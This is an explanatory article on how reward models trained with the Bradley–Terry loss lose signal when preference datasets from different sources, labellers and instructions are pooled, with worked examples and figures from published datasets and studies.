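# How reward models lose signal when preference data from different sources is pooled

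## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and how its signal is measured

A reward model scores answers to prompts, and developers train it to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give good answers when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. RLHF is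 now one of several training stages, and developers also train on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They also use reward models outside RLHF, for example to pick the best of several candidate answers or to filter training data.

The second step needs many comparisons. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) observe in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that developers would ideally collect preferences for each new application, but in practice often reuse a few public datasets. These datasets differ in subject, in who or what wrote the answers, and in how the comparisons were labelled. A pooled offline dataset is a fixed collection of comparisons from several such sources that the training code treats as a single dataset.

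### An invented dataset

Suppose a company wants a reward model for an assistant that gives household advice. It has answers from three generators, where a generator is the model or person that wrote an answer. The first is an early version of the company's own model, fine-tuned on example answers. The second is a later version of that model, after a round of human feedback. The third is a competitor's model. The two in-house versions are alignment policies, which are policies at some stage of alignment training whose answers are in the data.

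Contract workers compare the first batch of answers, with instructions to pick the more helpful answer. A year later, the company's own staff compare a second batch, with instructions to pick the safer answer and to mark down padding. A source is one combination of prompts, generators, labellers and rules.

An engineer merges the spreadsheets into one file with three columns: the prompt, the answer the labeller chose and the answer the labeller rejected. Each row is a preference pair. The engineer deletes the record of where each pair came from (which generators, which labeller, which instructions, what date) because the training code doesn't use it. The merged file usually also leaves out how strongly the labeller felt. Lambert writes that even when labellers give graded ratings, developers most often reduce them to chosen and rejected. Meta did use the difference in ratings in training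 for its Llama 2 language model, but dropped it for Llama 3 when the benefit shrank with scale.

One row of the preference data file contains a question about how to get red wine out of a wool rug, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score. It gives the prompt with the chosen answer a score of 1.5 and the prompt with the rejected answer a score of −0.5. The score gap, which is the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, is 2.

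### From score gaps to probabilities

To train on such a row, one needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x depends on the score gap alone:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 2 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that using this model doesn't require human values to be a single number with logistic noise. The model is popular because it yields a simple loss.

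That loss, for a row with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and training lowers its average over the file. The wine row costs 0.13 at a gap of 2. It would cost 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 2.13 at a gap of −2. Differentiating the loss shows how hard each row pulls on its gap: by 1 minus the probability that the model already gives to the label. At a gap of 2 the pull is 0.12. A row with the opposite label pulls the other way with a strength of 0.88.

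This is how the scores come to reflect strength of preference even though no row records it. Suppose a hundred labellers judge the same pair and 88 choose the first answer. At a gap of 2, the 88 weak pulls to widen the gap and the 12 strong pulls to narrow it cancel, so the gap stays there. If all hundred agree, no labels pull the other way, and the gap keeps growing for as long as training runs (typically a single pass through the data, according to Lambert, to avoid overfitting). In real data, few pairs get a hundred labels, so the balancing happens mostly across similar pairs. The raw size of a gap therefore reflects the agreement among the labels and some accidents of training.

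Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes none of this. Put 10 on both wine answers and the scores become 11.5 and 9.5, the gap is still 2, and the probability and the loss are what they were. The general proof, which Zhao gives, takes one line. If c(x) is any quantity that depends only on the prompt, then

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

A score of 1.5 by itself does not show whether an answer is good, because the comparisons only provide information about the gaps between scores for the same prompt. A reward model could give 8 to a poor answer to one prompt and −3 to an excellent answer to another without increasing its loss. Doubling all the scores would keep the order the same, but a gap of 2 would become 4, which raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred from 88% to 98%.

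A constant added to all of a prompt's scores drops out when choosing among answers to that prompt, but it matters when filtering answers to many prompts, because filtering compares scores across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted from each score the mean score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, which leaves every within-prompt ranking intact, and kept the top 30% of answers overall. On HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, the subtraction lowered the mean rating of the kept answers for all six of the main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The constants evidently carried useful information about the prompts, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine them.

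### Four measures of signal

**Accuracy** is the share of pairs held out from training in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Only the sign of the gap between the two scores matters, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 5. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of pairs, so the same reward model can be more accurate on one distribution than on another.

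Held-out rows from the company's file contain answers by its three generators, but once RLHF begins, the reward model scores answers by the policy being trained, which change with every update. Answers by that policy are called on-policy data, and all others are off-policy. Razin and colleagues trained several reward models for one small language model, each on a different mixture of the two. The reward model trained only on off-policy pairs ordered 76.2% of off-policy pairs correctly but just 58.7% of on-policy pairs. The one trained only on on-policy pairs ordered 63.0% of off-policy pairs and 66.0% of on-policy pairs correctly. The preference labels came from another reward model instead of people, so these figures don't reflect human disagreement, and results with human labels might be less clear.

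Two reward models with the same accuracy may not be equally useful for training, because they can make mistakes on different pairs and those mistakes can push the policy in different directions. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) derives this for one kind of policy update and offers it as a possible reason why scores on a fixed test set predict training results poorly. It does not measure how much of the discrepancy this effect explains.

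**The size of the score gap** is usually measured as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over held-out pairs. It can fall a long way before accuracy falls much. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, with the chosen and rejected labels randomly swapped in 0% to 50% of the pairs. The mean gap fell steadily as the share of swaps rose. Accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, and with DeBERTa, a small model, it stayed above 61% up to 30% swaps. It fell to chance, 50%, only when half the labels were swapped.

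Shen and colleagues found similar results on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while the predicted probabilities clustered around 50%. If the best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean an accuracy of about 55%, which is close to guessing.

**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines it for pairs of answers. If a calibrated model gives the first answer a 70% chance of being chosen, for example, labellers choose it in 70% of such cases. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting the predictions into bins, taking the difference between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the differences, weighted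 by bin size. Shen and colleagues explain that each preference pair has to be included once in each order, because if the chosen answer always comes first, the first answer always wins and there is no meaningful frequency to compare with the predictions.

With that method, the calibration error on the UltraFeedback dataset fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. Flipping labels made the reward model flatter, and the lower error suggests that the original model had been overconfident.

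Calibration figures can also hide the size of the gaps. *WildReward* (2026) fits a scale factor and a shift to the raw gaps on half of the test data, and reports that the resulting probabilities have an error below 3% on the other half. A model whose gaps were all ten times smaller would do equally well on this test, because the fitted scale factor would compensate. Thies and colleagues compared calibration with accuracy on RewardBench 2, where the reward model must find the best of four answers. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weakest on mathematics and on instructions with precise constraints.

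**Within-policy spread** is how much the scores vary among several answers that one policy gives to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues measure it as a variance and show that it equals half the mean squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy. It therefore also measures gap size, but for on-policy answers and without needing labels. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies the variance by c², so comparing this variance between reward models makes sense only when their scores are on a common scale.

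A reward model can rank responses with perfect accuracy and still give them scores that differ very little. Razin and colleagues built such a model by shrinking the differences between their true scores without changing the order. Its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.630 for a model with 66.0% on-policy accuracy, and policy training was slower with it than with the less accurate model.

However, a wider spread of scores doesn't always mean more signal. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) considers answers whose true quality comes in steps, with a score that follows the steps plus an error of less than half a step. Every better answer then outscores every worse one, but equally good answers still get different scores, and those differences are noise. If the errors are uniform over the permitted range, the scores of two equally good answers differ by more than a quarter of a step 56% of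 the time.

### Flat scores and lost order

Take the wine question again, with four answers, A to D, and suppose for now that everyone agrees A is best and D is worst. The scores are invented.

| Answer, best first | Original scores | Flattened scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D | −2.0 | −0.4 |

Both columns rank all six possible pairs correctly, so accuracy is 100% in each. But the mean gap falls from 2.67 to 0.53, the score variance falls from 3.25 to 0.13, and the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A to B falls from 88% to 60%. This shrinking of score gaps towards zero is called flattening, whether or not the order changes. Multiplying by five restores the original scores here, but no single multiplier would undo flattening that affects some prompts more than others. Ordinary estimation errors are also more likely to reverse the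 order of two responses when the gap between their scores is small.

In the next table the same four numbers go to different answers.

| Answer, best first | Length in words | Scores that follow quality | Scores that follow length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 40 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| C | 200 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 80 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The variance is 3.25 in both columns, and the gaps, ignoring their direction, are as large as before. But the scores in the last column rank only three of the six pairs correctly, which the spread alone doesn't show. Length acts as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in the training data without being what the labellers valued. Something similar happened in the label-swapping experiment of *Aligning to Illusions*, where the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels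 swapped, even though the labels then held no information about which answer was better.

The last column shows signal loss, meaning that the reward model can no longer separate better from worse answers where someone will use it. Flattening alone does not prove signal loss. Suppose instead that the company's two groups of labellers disagree: the contract workers prefer A to B 95% of the time, while the staff, who dislike padding, do so only 25% of the time. In an even mixture, A wins 60% of the time. The flattened gap of 0.4 is then exactly right for the merged file, and a calibration test on held-out rows would confirm it. But the same gap badly understates a strong preference if the assistant serves people like the contract workers, and it ranks the wrong answer first if the assistant serves people like the staff.

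The merged file has no column that distinguishes these situations. When does pooling only shrink the differences between a reward model's scores, and when does it also make the model rank responses in the wrong order?

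## How the collection of preference data limits what can be learned

What a reward model can learn from preference data depends partly on decisions developers make before pooling the data. They decide who writes the prompts, which models generate the responses, which two responses are compared, who judges them, what instructions the judges follow, and what format the judgments take. Each choice leaves some comparisons out of the data. A reward model may still score the missing cases sensibly because it starts as a language model with a lot of earlier training, but it won't have learned to do so from the preference labels.

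Five public datasets show how much collection choices vary. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge instead of people. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on harmful requests. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) adds direct preferences for pairs of answers that already had separate ratings. The fifth dataset consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. Researchers still train on some of the older datasets. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses HH-RLHF and a 10,000-row subset of PKU-SafeRLHF.

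| Decision | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Crowdworkers, in live chats | Six existing collections | Website visitors | Mostly language models, by category of harm | General requests, no unsafe content |
| Generators | Anthropic models at three stages of alignment | 17 models from several developers | Models from many developers | Three small models based on Meta's Llama | Several models |
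| Pairing | Answers from one model or two | Four models drawn at random per prompt | Two models, names hidden | Answers with low textual similarity | Two answers per prompt |
| Judge | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | The visitor who wrote the prompt | People and an AI system together | Three to five contract workers |
| Question | Which is more helpful, or which is more harmful? | How good is each answer on four aspects? | Which is better? | Helpfulness and harmlessness separately, or one overall choice | Which is better, and by how much? |
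| Label | Choice only, weakest preferences dropped | Scores from 1 to 5 | Choice, ties allowed | Two choices or one | Choice with three degrees of strength, plus ratings |

### Who wrote the prompts

The prompts determine which subjects the data cover. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers wrote them while chatting with Anthropic's models. Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The crowdworkers seldom asked for code, so a reward model can learn little from the dataset about what makes one program better than another. Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six existing collections, two of which test truthfulness. For PKU-SafeRLHF, two language models wrote 78% of the prompts, covering 19 categories of harm, from insults to human trafficking, at three levels of severity.

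A pooled dataset covers more subjects than any of its sources, which is a large part of why people pool data. But its comparisons on harmful requests then come mostly from different annotators, response-generating models and instructions than its comparisons on essays or recipes. If the reward model scores harmful requests oddly, the cause may be these differences in collection rather than the subject.

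A reward model can score well on a subject that its preference data didn't cover. The data of Wang and colleagues exclude unsafe content, yet the reward model they trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 94.6% in the safety category of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. That category compares refusals of unsafe requests with answers that comply. They built this reward model from a Llama model that Meta had already trained as an assistant, and the ability probably came from there.

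### Which models answered

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF in three tranches, each with answers generated in a different way. The base tranche came from a model trained to behave as if example dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant preceded every chat. For the next tranche, the same model usually wrote 16 candidate answers, and a reward model trained on the base tranche picked the best to show to the crowdworker. This is rejection sampling, though Lambert uses the term for a training method in which developers also fine-tune the model on the selected answers. The online tranche came from a series of RLHF-trained models that Anthropic replaced about once a week for five weeks.

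| Tranche | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The final reward model, trained on all three tranches, was least accurate on the newest answers. Anthropic attributes this to good answers being harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. That is plausible, but the group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Anthropic expected that their quality had improved.

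About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons come from the base tranche. The pooled file therefore contains almost no information about how crowdworkers would rank two answers to a harmful request from a policy trained with RLHF, which are the answers a developer would use the reward model to score.

Anthropic trained one policy with 44,000 base comparisons and another with about 15,000 from each tranche, keeping the total dataset size and the settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the pooled data. The experiment covered only helpfulness. It had no run with 44,000 online comparisons, so the benefit could have come from the newer answers rather than the pooling.

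Cui and colleagues used a pool of 17 models to get varied answers. A pool like this carries a risk: if one strong model often writes bulleted lists and no other model does, lists will predict the label. To reduce this risk, they included models of several sizes from the same series, so that answers in the same style could be good or bad. Ji and colleagues used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, partly because other researchers could afford to run RLHF at that size. Their labellers never saw an answer better than those models could write, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores better ones.

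HH-RLHF also lacks human-written answers. In one test, someone asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing, and the other is a fluent explanation with subtle errors. Anthropic's reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. Anthropic suggests this may be because people wrote the test answers, while the training answers all came from models. Another possible reason is that the crowdworkers did little fact-checking.

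### How two answers came to be compared

Labellers have little basis for choosing between two nearly identical answers. Shen and colleagues measured how similar the answers in each pair were by converting each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. HH-RLHF contains far more pairs of similar answers than UltraFeedback, which is consistent with its answers coming from closely related models.

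The researchers then trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with reward models trained on random samples of the same size. Training on dissimilar pairs often gave higher accuracy with a model of 350 million parameters, but made little difference with models of 1 billion parameters or more. Textual similarity therefore doesn't seem to hinder larger models much, at least on test pairs from the same datasets.

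Two answers can be worded quite differently and still be the same in the respect on which the people judging them disagree. For example, someone who writes to a chatbot about a bereavement may want religious comfort. If both answers are secular, choosing between them won't reveal that preference.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the variety in people's preferences with the variety in language models' answers. It used two dimensions that political scientists had found in worldwide surveys of values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress physical and economic security, to self-expression values. When 15,000 people in five countries chose between answers to everyday prompts, their choices varied widely within each country. The 21 language models varied much less. In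 English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling a model several times, independently and with some randomness. In one study, on average only 15% of the sets of four answers drawn this way contained at least one answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. Asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values, raised the shares to 60% and 53%.

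To test whether this affects learning, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and compared three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from one model, independent samples from 21 models, and answers that one model wrote together when asked for diversity. A judge based on GPT-4o chose the answer closest to a target value, such as tradition. The researchers trained language models on these choices, and the same judge compared each trained model with the original, so a 50% win rate would mean no change. Win rates were between 50% and 65% after fine-tuning on answers from the 21 models, and between 55% and 96% after fine-tuning on the single model's diverse answers. The diverse answers did worse in only one setting, in which an 8-billion-parameter model was not fine-tuned but saw ten examples of survival values in its prompt. It won 43% of comparisons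 when the examples came from the diverse answers and 49% when they came from the 21 models.

These experiments trained policies, using an AI system in place of people, so they don't directly measure what happens to a reward model. The same problem should affect reward models, though, because they can't learn a preference from pairs that never differ in the relevant way. The result also shows that adding generators to a dataset doesn't always add the variety that matters.

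Zhang and colleagues used these findings to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose from one ordinary answer and three answers written together to be diverse.

### Who judged

A reward model can only learn distinctions that the judges noticed. Anthropic didn't expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

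HH-RLHF doesn't record which of its 115 labellers judged which pair, and only one person judged each prompt. If two similar pairs have opposite labels, researchers can't tell whether two people have different tastes or one of them made a mistake. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median labeller made 67 comparisons. That is enough to study how people disagree about a single prompt and what one person tends to prefer.

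An AI judge is cheaper and more consistent than human annotators, but it has biases, which some of the models that generate the answers may share. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 wrote some of the answers and judged all of them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a less obvious version of the problem, in which a judge favours a model trained on the judge's outputs.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model, called the student, was fine-tuned on each set of answers. The large models then judged the students against each other in pairs. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. GPT-4o's figure is a fifth above the 50% average, so the leakage is 20%. The final score averages the leakage over both students.

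The effect depends a lot on which models are involved. The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the small model, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The effect also weakened as the judge and generator became less closely related. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the judges, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

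This score shows that the judges differ, but not whether each one overrates its own student or underrates the other's. Li and colleagues also checked GPT-4 against human labels, using pairs in which one answer came from a related model. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 sometimes chose the related model's. It made this mistake at a rate 17.8 percentage points higher than the opposite mistake.

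One of their experiments is closer to how developers build preference data. The large models only labelled which of two answers was better, and wrote no answers for the students to copy. The researchers then trained the students on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The score was just 5.2%, so a judge's labels alone seem to pass on much less of its preferences than its written answers do.

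The problem may also show up in reward models' test scores. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with Skywork-Reward, whose training data included GPT-4 judgments. On difficult test pairs labelled by people, the two scored within 2.2 percentage points of each other. On pairs labelled by GPT-4, Skywork-Reward was 10.8 to 19.2 points ahead. Wang and colleagues suggest the training data as one possible explanation. If they're right, pooling in GPT-4's labels can raise a reward model's score on GPT-4-labelled tests without making it better at predicting what people prefer.

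### What the judges had to decide

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers two tasks. In ordinary chats, they picked the more helpful and honest answer. In red-teaming chats, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful answer, and the chat continued from there. Because the choices have opposite meanings, engineers have to invert the red-teaming labels before training. The harmlessness comparisons that Ji and colleagues used in training also list the more harmful answer as the winner. Merging such data with other datasets and treating every winner as the better answer would teach the reward model to prefer harmful answers.

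When Anthropic collected preference data on harmful requests, people chose the worse answer at each turn, which steered the chats away from good behaviour. After the first turn, the data rarely show what a skilful reply to a harmful request looks like, and a reply like "I can't answer that" is enough to get a high score. Anthropic had hoped for a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF, and it advised others to have people pick the better answer.

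The two tasks conflict so strongly that reward models trained on only one of them did worse than chance on the other. Anthropic suspects that a reward model trained on both first classifies the conversation by task and then scores it accordingly. That would work as long as the prompt makes the task clear. Even so, the model trained on both was slightly underconfident, with smaller score gaps than the labels justified, while the one trained only on helpfulness was well calibrated.

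Another approach is to ask annotators about helpfulness and harmlessness separately for every pair. *Safe RLHF* (2023) recommends this so that the tension between the two doesn't bias the labels. Ji and colleagues collected both separate labels and single overall choices, 166,800 in all. Policies trained with the separate labels beat their starting models on helpfulness in 87% to 88% of comparisons, against 81% to 84% with the overall choices. On harmlessness, they won 87% to 94% of comparisons, against 86% to 89%. The training method also differed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the separate labels.

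The bigger advantage of labelling usefulness and risk separately is that developers can decide how to weigh them after the labels are collected. When a labeller prefers a cautious answer to a more useful but riskier one, a single overall label doesn't record how much the risk affected that choice, so a developer who wants a different balance would have to collect new labels.

### Ratings and direct preferences

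People can rate each answer on its own or say which of two they prefer. Wang and colleagues compared the two formats on the same prompts and answers. Labellers first rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not call a tie.

Ratings and side-by-side comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the strength of preference. But labellers still preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. A rating of 3 means "mostly helpful", which covers a range, so two answers that might deserve 2.6 and 3.4 on a finer scale would both get a 3. For example, two answers about a wine stain might both recommend blotting and cold water, while only one says to test the method on a hidden corner of the rug first. Both are mostly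 helpful, but the one that recommends the test is clearly better when a labeller compares them.

However, the 45.5% figure is probably too high. Three to five people judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments, averaged them and rounded the result. If five people can't see any difference and pick "slightly better" for one answer or the other at random, at least three will always agree, so the pair will always have a winner. With three people, the pair will have a winner a quarter of the time.

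Both formats worked about equally well for training. The best reward model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best one trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7. The latter needed to know how strong each preference was. It used the loss

L = −m log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A strong preference therefore counts as much as three slight ones. Without m, the score was 91.5. Training on ratings first and then on preferences with this loss gave 93.7, which suggests that the preferences do add something. Without m, though, the second step lowered the score from 93.0 to 92.7. These are small differences on a single benchmark.

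One way to merge rating and preference datasets is to convert the ratings into preferences by making the higher-rated answer the winner. In early experiments by Wang and colleagues, Bradley–Terry reward models trained on these converted preferences were worse than those trained on real preferences. Pairs with equal ratings have no winner under this rule, so fine distinctions between their answers are lost.

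How the judge is asked to score answers may also matter. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four answers to a prompt together, on four aspects, to keep its standards consistent. In a second version, GPT-4 was given one answer at a time and gave each an overall score. On WebGPT, a human-labelled dataset that neither reward model was trained on, the model trained on the joint scores was right on 65.2% of pairs and the other on 62.0%. Because the versions differed both in how many answers were scored at once and in what was scored, it isn't clear which change helped.

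Direct preferences also don't show whether the preferred answer was good. Wang and colleagues let labellers mark both answers as invalid, but left those judgments out of the training data. They also removed the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. Agreement between labellers rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anthropic similarly dropped the weakest preferences from HH-RLHF. Such filters remove close calls as well as noise, so the remaining labels show more agreement than the labellers actually had. Because score gaps reflect agreement among labels, they will tend to be larger than in unfiltered data. When sources are pooled, one may seem to have clearer preferences only because it was filtered more heavily.

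### What a pooled dataset needs to record

In HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, which would be a real difference in quality, or that people may favour whatever they read last, which would be a bias. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a record of which model wrote each answer and the order in which the labeller saw them. The other problems in this section require similar records.

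| What to record | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Prompt, its author and the collection it came from | Effects of the subject and effects of the labelling |
| Generator of each answer, with version, alignment stage and sampling settings | Better answers and a recognisable style |
| How the two answers were selected | Indifferent labellers and answers with no relevant difference |
| Anonymous labeller ID, or name and version of the AI judge | Differences between people and one person's mistakes; human taste and the taste of a related model |
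| Full instructions, and whether the winner is the better or the worse answer | Conflicting rules and conflicting people |
| Every original judgment, including ratings, strength and ties | A weak preference that everyone shares and strong preferences that cancel out |
| Order in which the labeller saw the answers | Quality and position |
| Filters, and how many pairs each one removed | Real agreement and agreement created by filtering |
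| Date and batch | A stable preference and a change over time |

Even a complete record can't separate the effects of causes that always change together. At the invented household-advice company, the labellers, the instructions and the date all changed between the two batches. The engineer could see from the record that all three had changed, but not which change made the labels conflict. To find out, the company would need both groups of labellers to judge some of the same pairs under both sets of instructions.

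## Why conflicting or noisy labels shrink score differences

Suppose the household-advice company does ask both groups of labellers to judge the same pair, and they disagree. The merged file doesn't record the group, so the reward model fits one score gap to all the labels for the pair. In effect, it averages the groups' probabilities rather than their score gaps, and the two averages differ because the logistic function is curved.

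### One gap for two sources

Let source s supply a share wₛ of the labels for a pair, and let dₛ be the gap that would fit its labels alone. The share of all labels that favour the first answer is then

p = Σ wₛ σ(dₛ)

and the inverse of the logistic function turns this probability back into a gap:

d = log(p / (1 − p))

Here are two cases in which each source supplies half of the labels.

| Gaps in the two sources | Probabilities | Average probability | Pooled gap | Average of the two gaps |
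|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 95.3% and 50% | 72.6% | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| 2 and −1 | 88.1% and 26.9% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 0.5 |

In the first case, one source has a clear preference and the other is indifferent. A stronger preference in the first source would hardly widen the pooled gap. Even if its labellers chose the first answer every time, the average probability would only reach 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. In the second case, the sources prefer different answers, so their labels mostly cancel out.

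With two equally large sources, the pooled gap is never wider than the average of their gaps. For example, the company's two groups preferred answer A to answer B 95% and 25% of the time, which correspond to gaps of 2.94 and −1.10. The average of these gaps is 0.92, but the pooled gap is 0.41.

This calculation treats each pair separately. With three or more answers to a prompt, the pooled gaps may be inconsistent. Suppose one source puts A 3 points above B and B level with C, while the other puts A level with B and B 3 points above C. The pooled gaps are 0.98 for A over B, 0.98 for B over C, and 3 for A over C, because both sources agree on that last pair. But the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is only about 1.95. When all three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest at gaps of 1.18, 1.18 and 2.36. The disagreement about B therefore shrinks the gap between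 A and C from 3 to 2.36, even though the sources agree on that gap.

### Labels flipped at random

Some wrong labels come from tiredness or a misplaced click rather than a difference of opinion. Suppose a random share ε of the labels is the reverse of what the labellers meant. The share that favours the first answer becomes

p′ = (1 − ε) σ(d) + ε (1 − σ(d)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(d)

With 30% of labels flipped, a true gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.88, or about 65%, which corresponds to a learned gap of 0.63. However strongly people prefer an answer, the learned gap can't exceed log((1 − ε) / ε), because σ(d) can't exceed 1 and so p′ can't exceed 1 − ε. At 30% flips, this limit is 0.85.

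| True gap | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Cap | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

The order of the scores stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, because p′ still rises whenever σ(d) rises. But wide gaps shrink by a larger factor than narrow ones, so multiplying all the scores by a constant would not restore the original gaps. At 30% flips, doubling the true gap from 2 to 4 adds only 0.18 to the learned gap, so an excellent answer and a good one end up at nearly the same distance above a bad one.

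The labels also need to be numerous enough to rank the answers reliably. If 60% of people prefer an answer and 30% of the labels are flipped at random, its share of the labels falls to 54%. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. The number of labels needed to detect a small lead is proportional to the inverse square of the lead, so detecting this one takes about six times as many labels.

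Errors from different stages also accumulate. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong and a random 30% of all its labels are then flipped, 38% end up wrong. The total is less than 50% because some flips correct earlier errors. The cap on the score difference falls to 0.49.

### Omitted variables and differences in scale

An older result shows this shrinkage in logistic regression, which uses the same function as reward models to predict a yes-or-no outcome from several variables. Leaving out a variable that affects the outcome pulls the coefficients of the others towards zero, even when the omitted variable is unrelated to them. Ordinary linear regression doesn't have this problem.

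Suppose the first of two answers about the wine stain recommends testing the method on a hidden corner of the rug, and every labeller values that advice enough to produce a score gap of 1. The first answer is also longer. Half of the labellers like long answers, which raises their gap to 3, and the other half dislike them, which lowers theirs to −1. Pooling their labels gives a gap of 0.45, less than the 1 produced by the advice everyone values, even though the tastes in length cancel out on average. The gap shrinks because it measures preference relative to how unpredictable the labels are, and anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as a labeller's taste in length, makes them less predictable.

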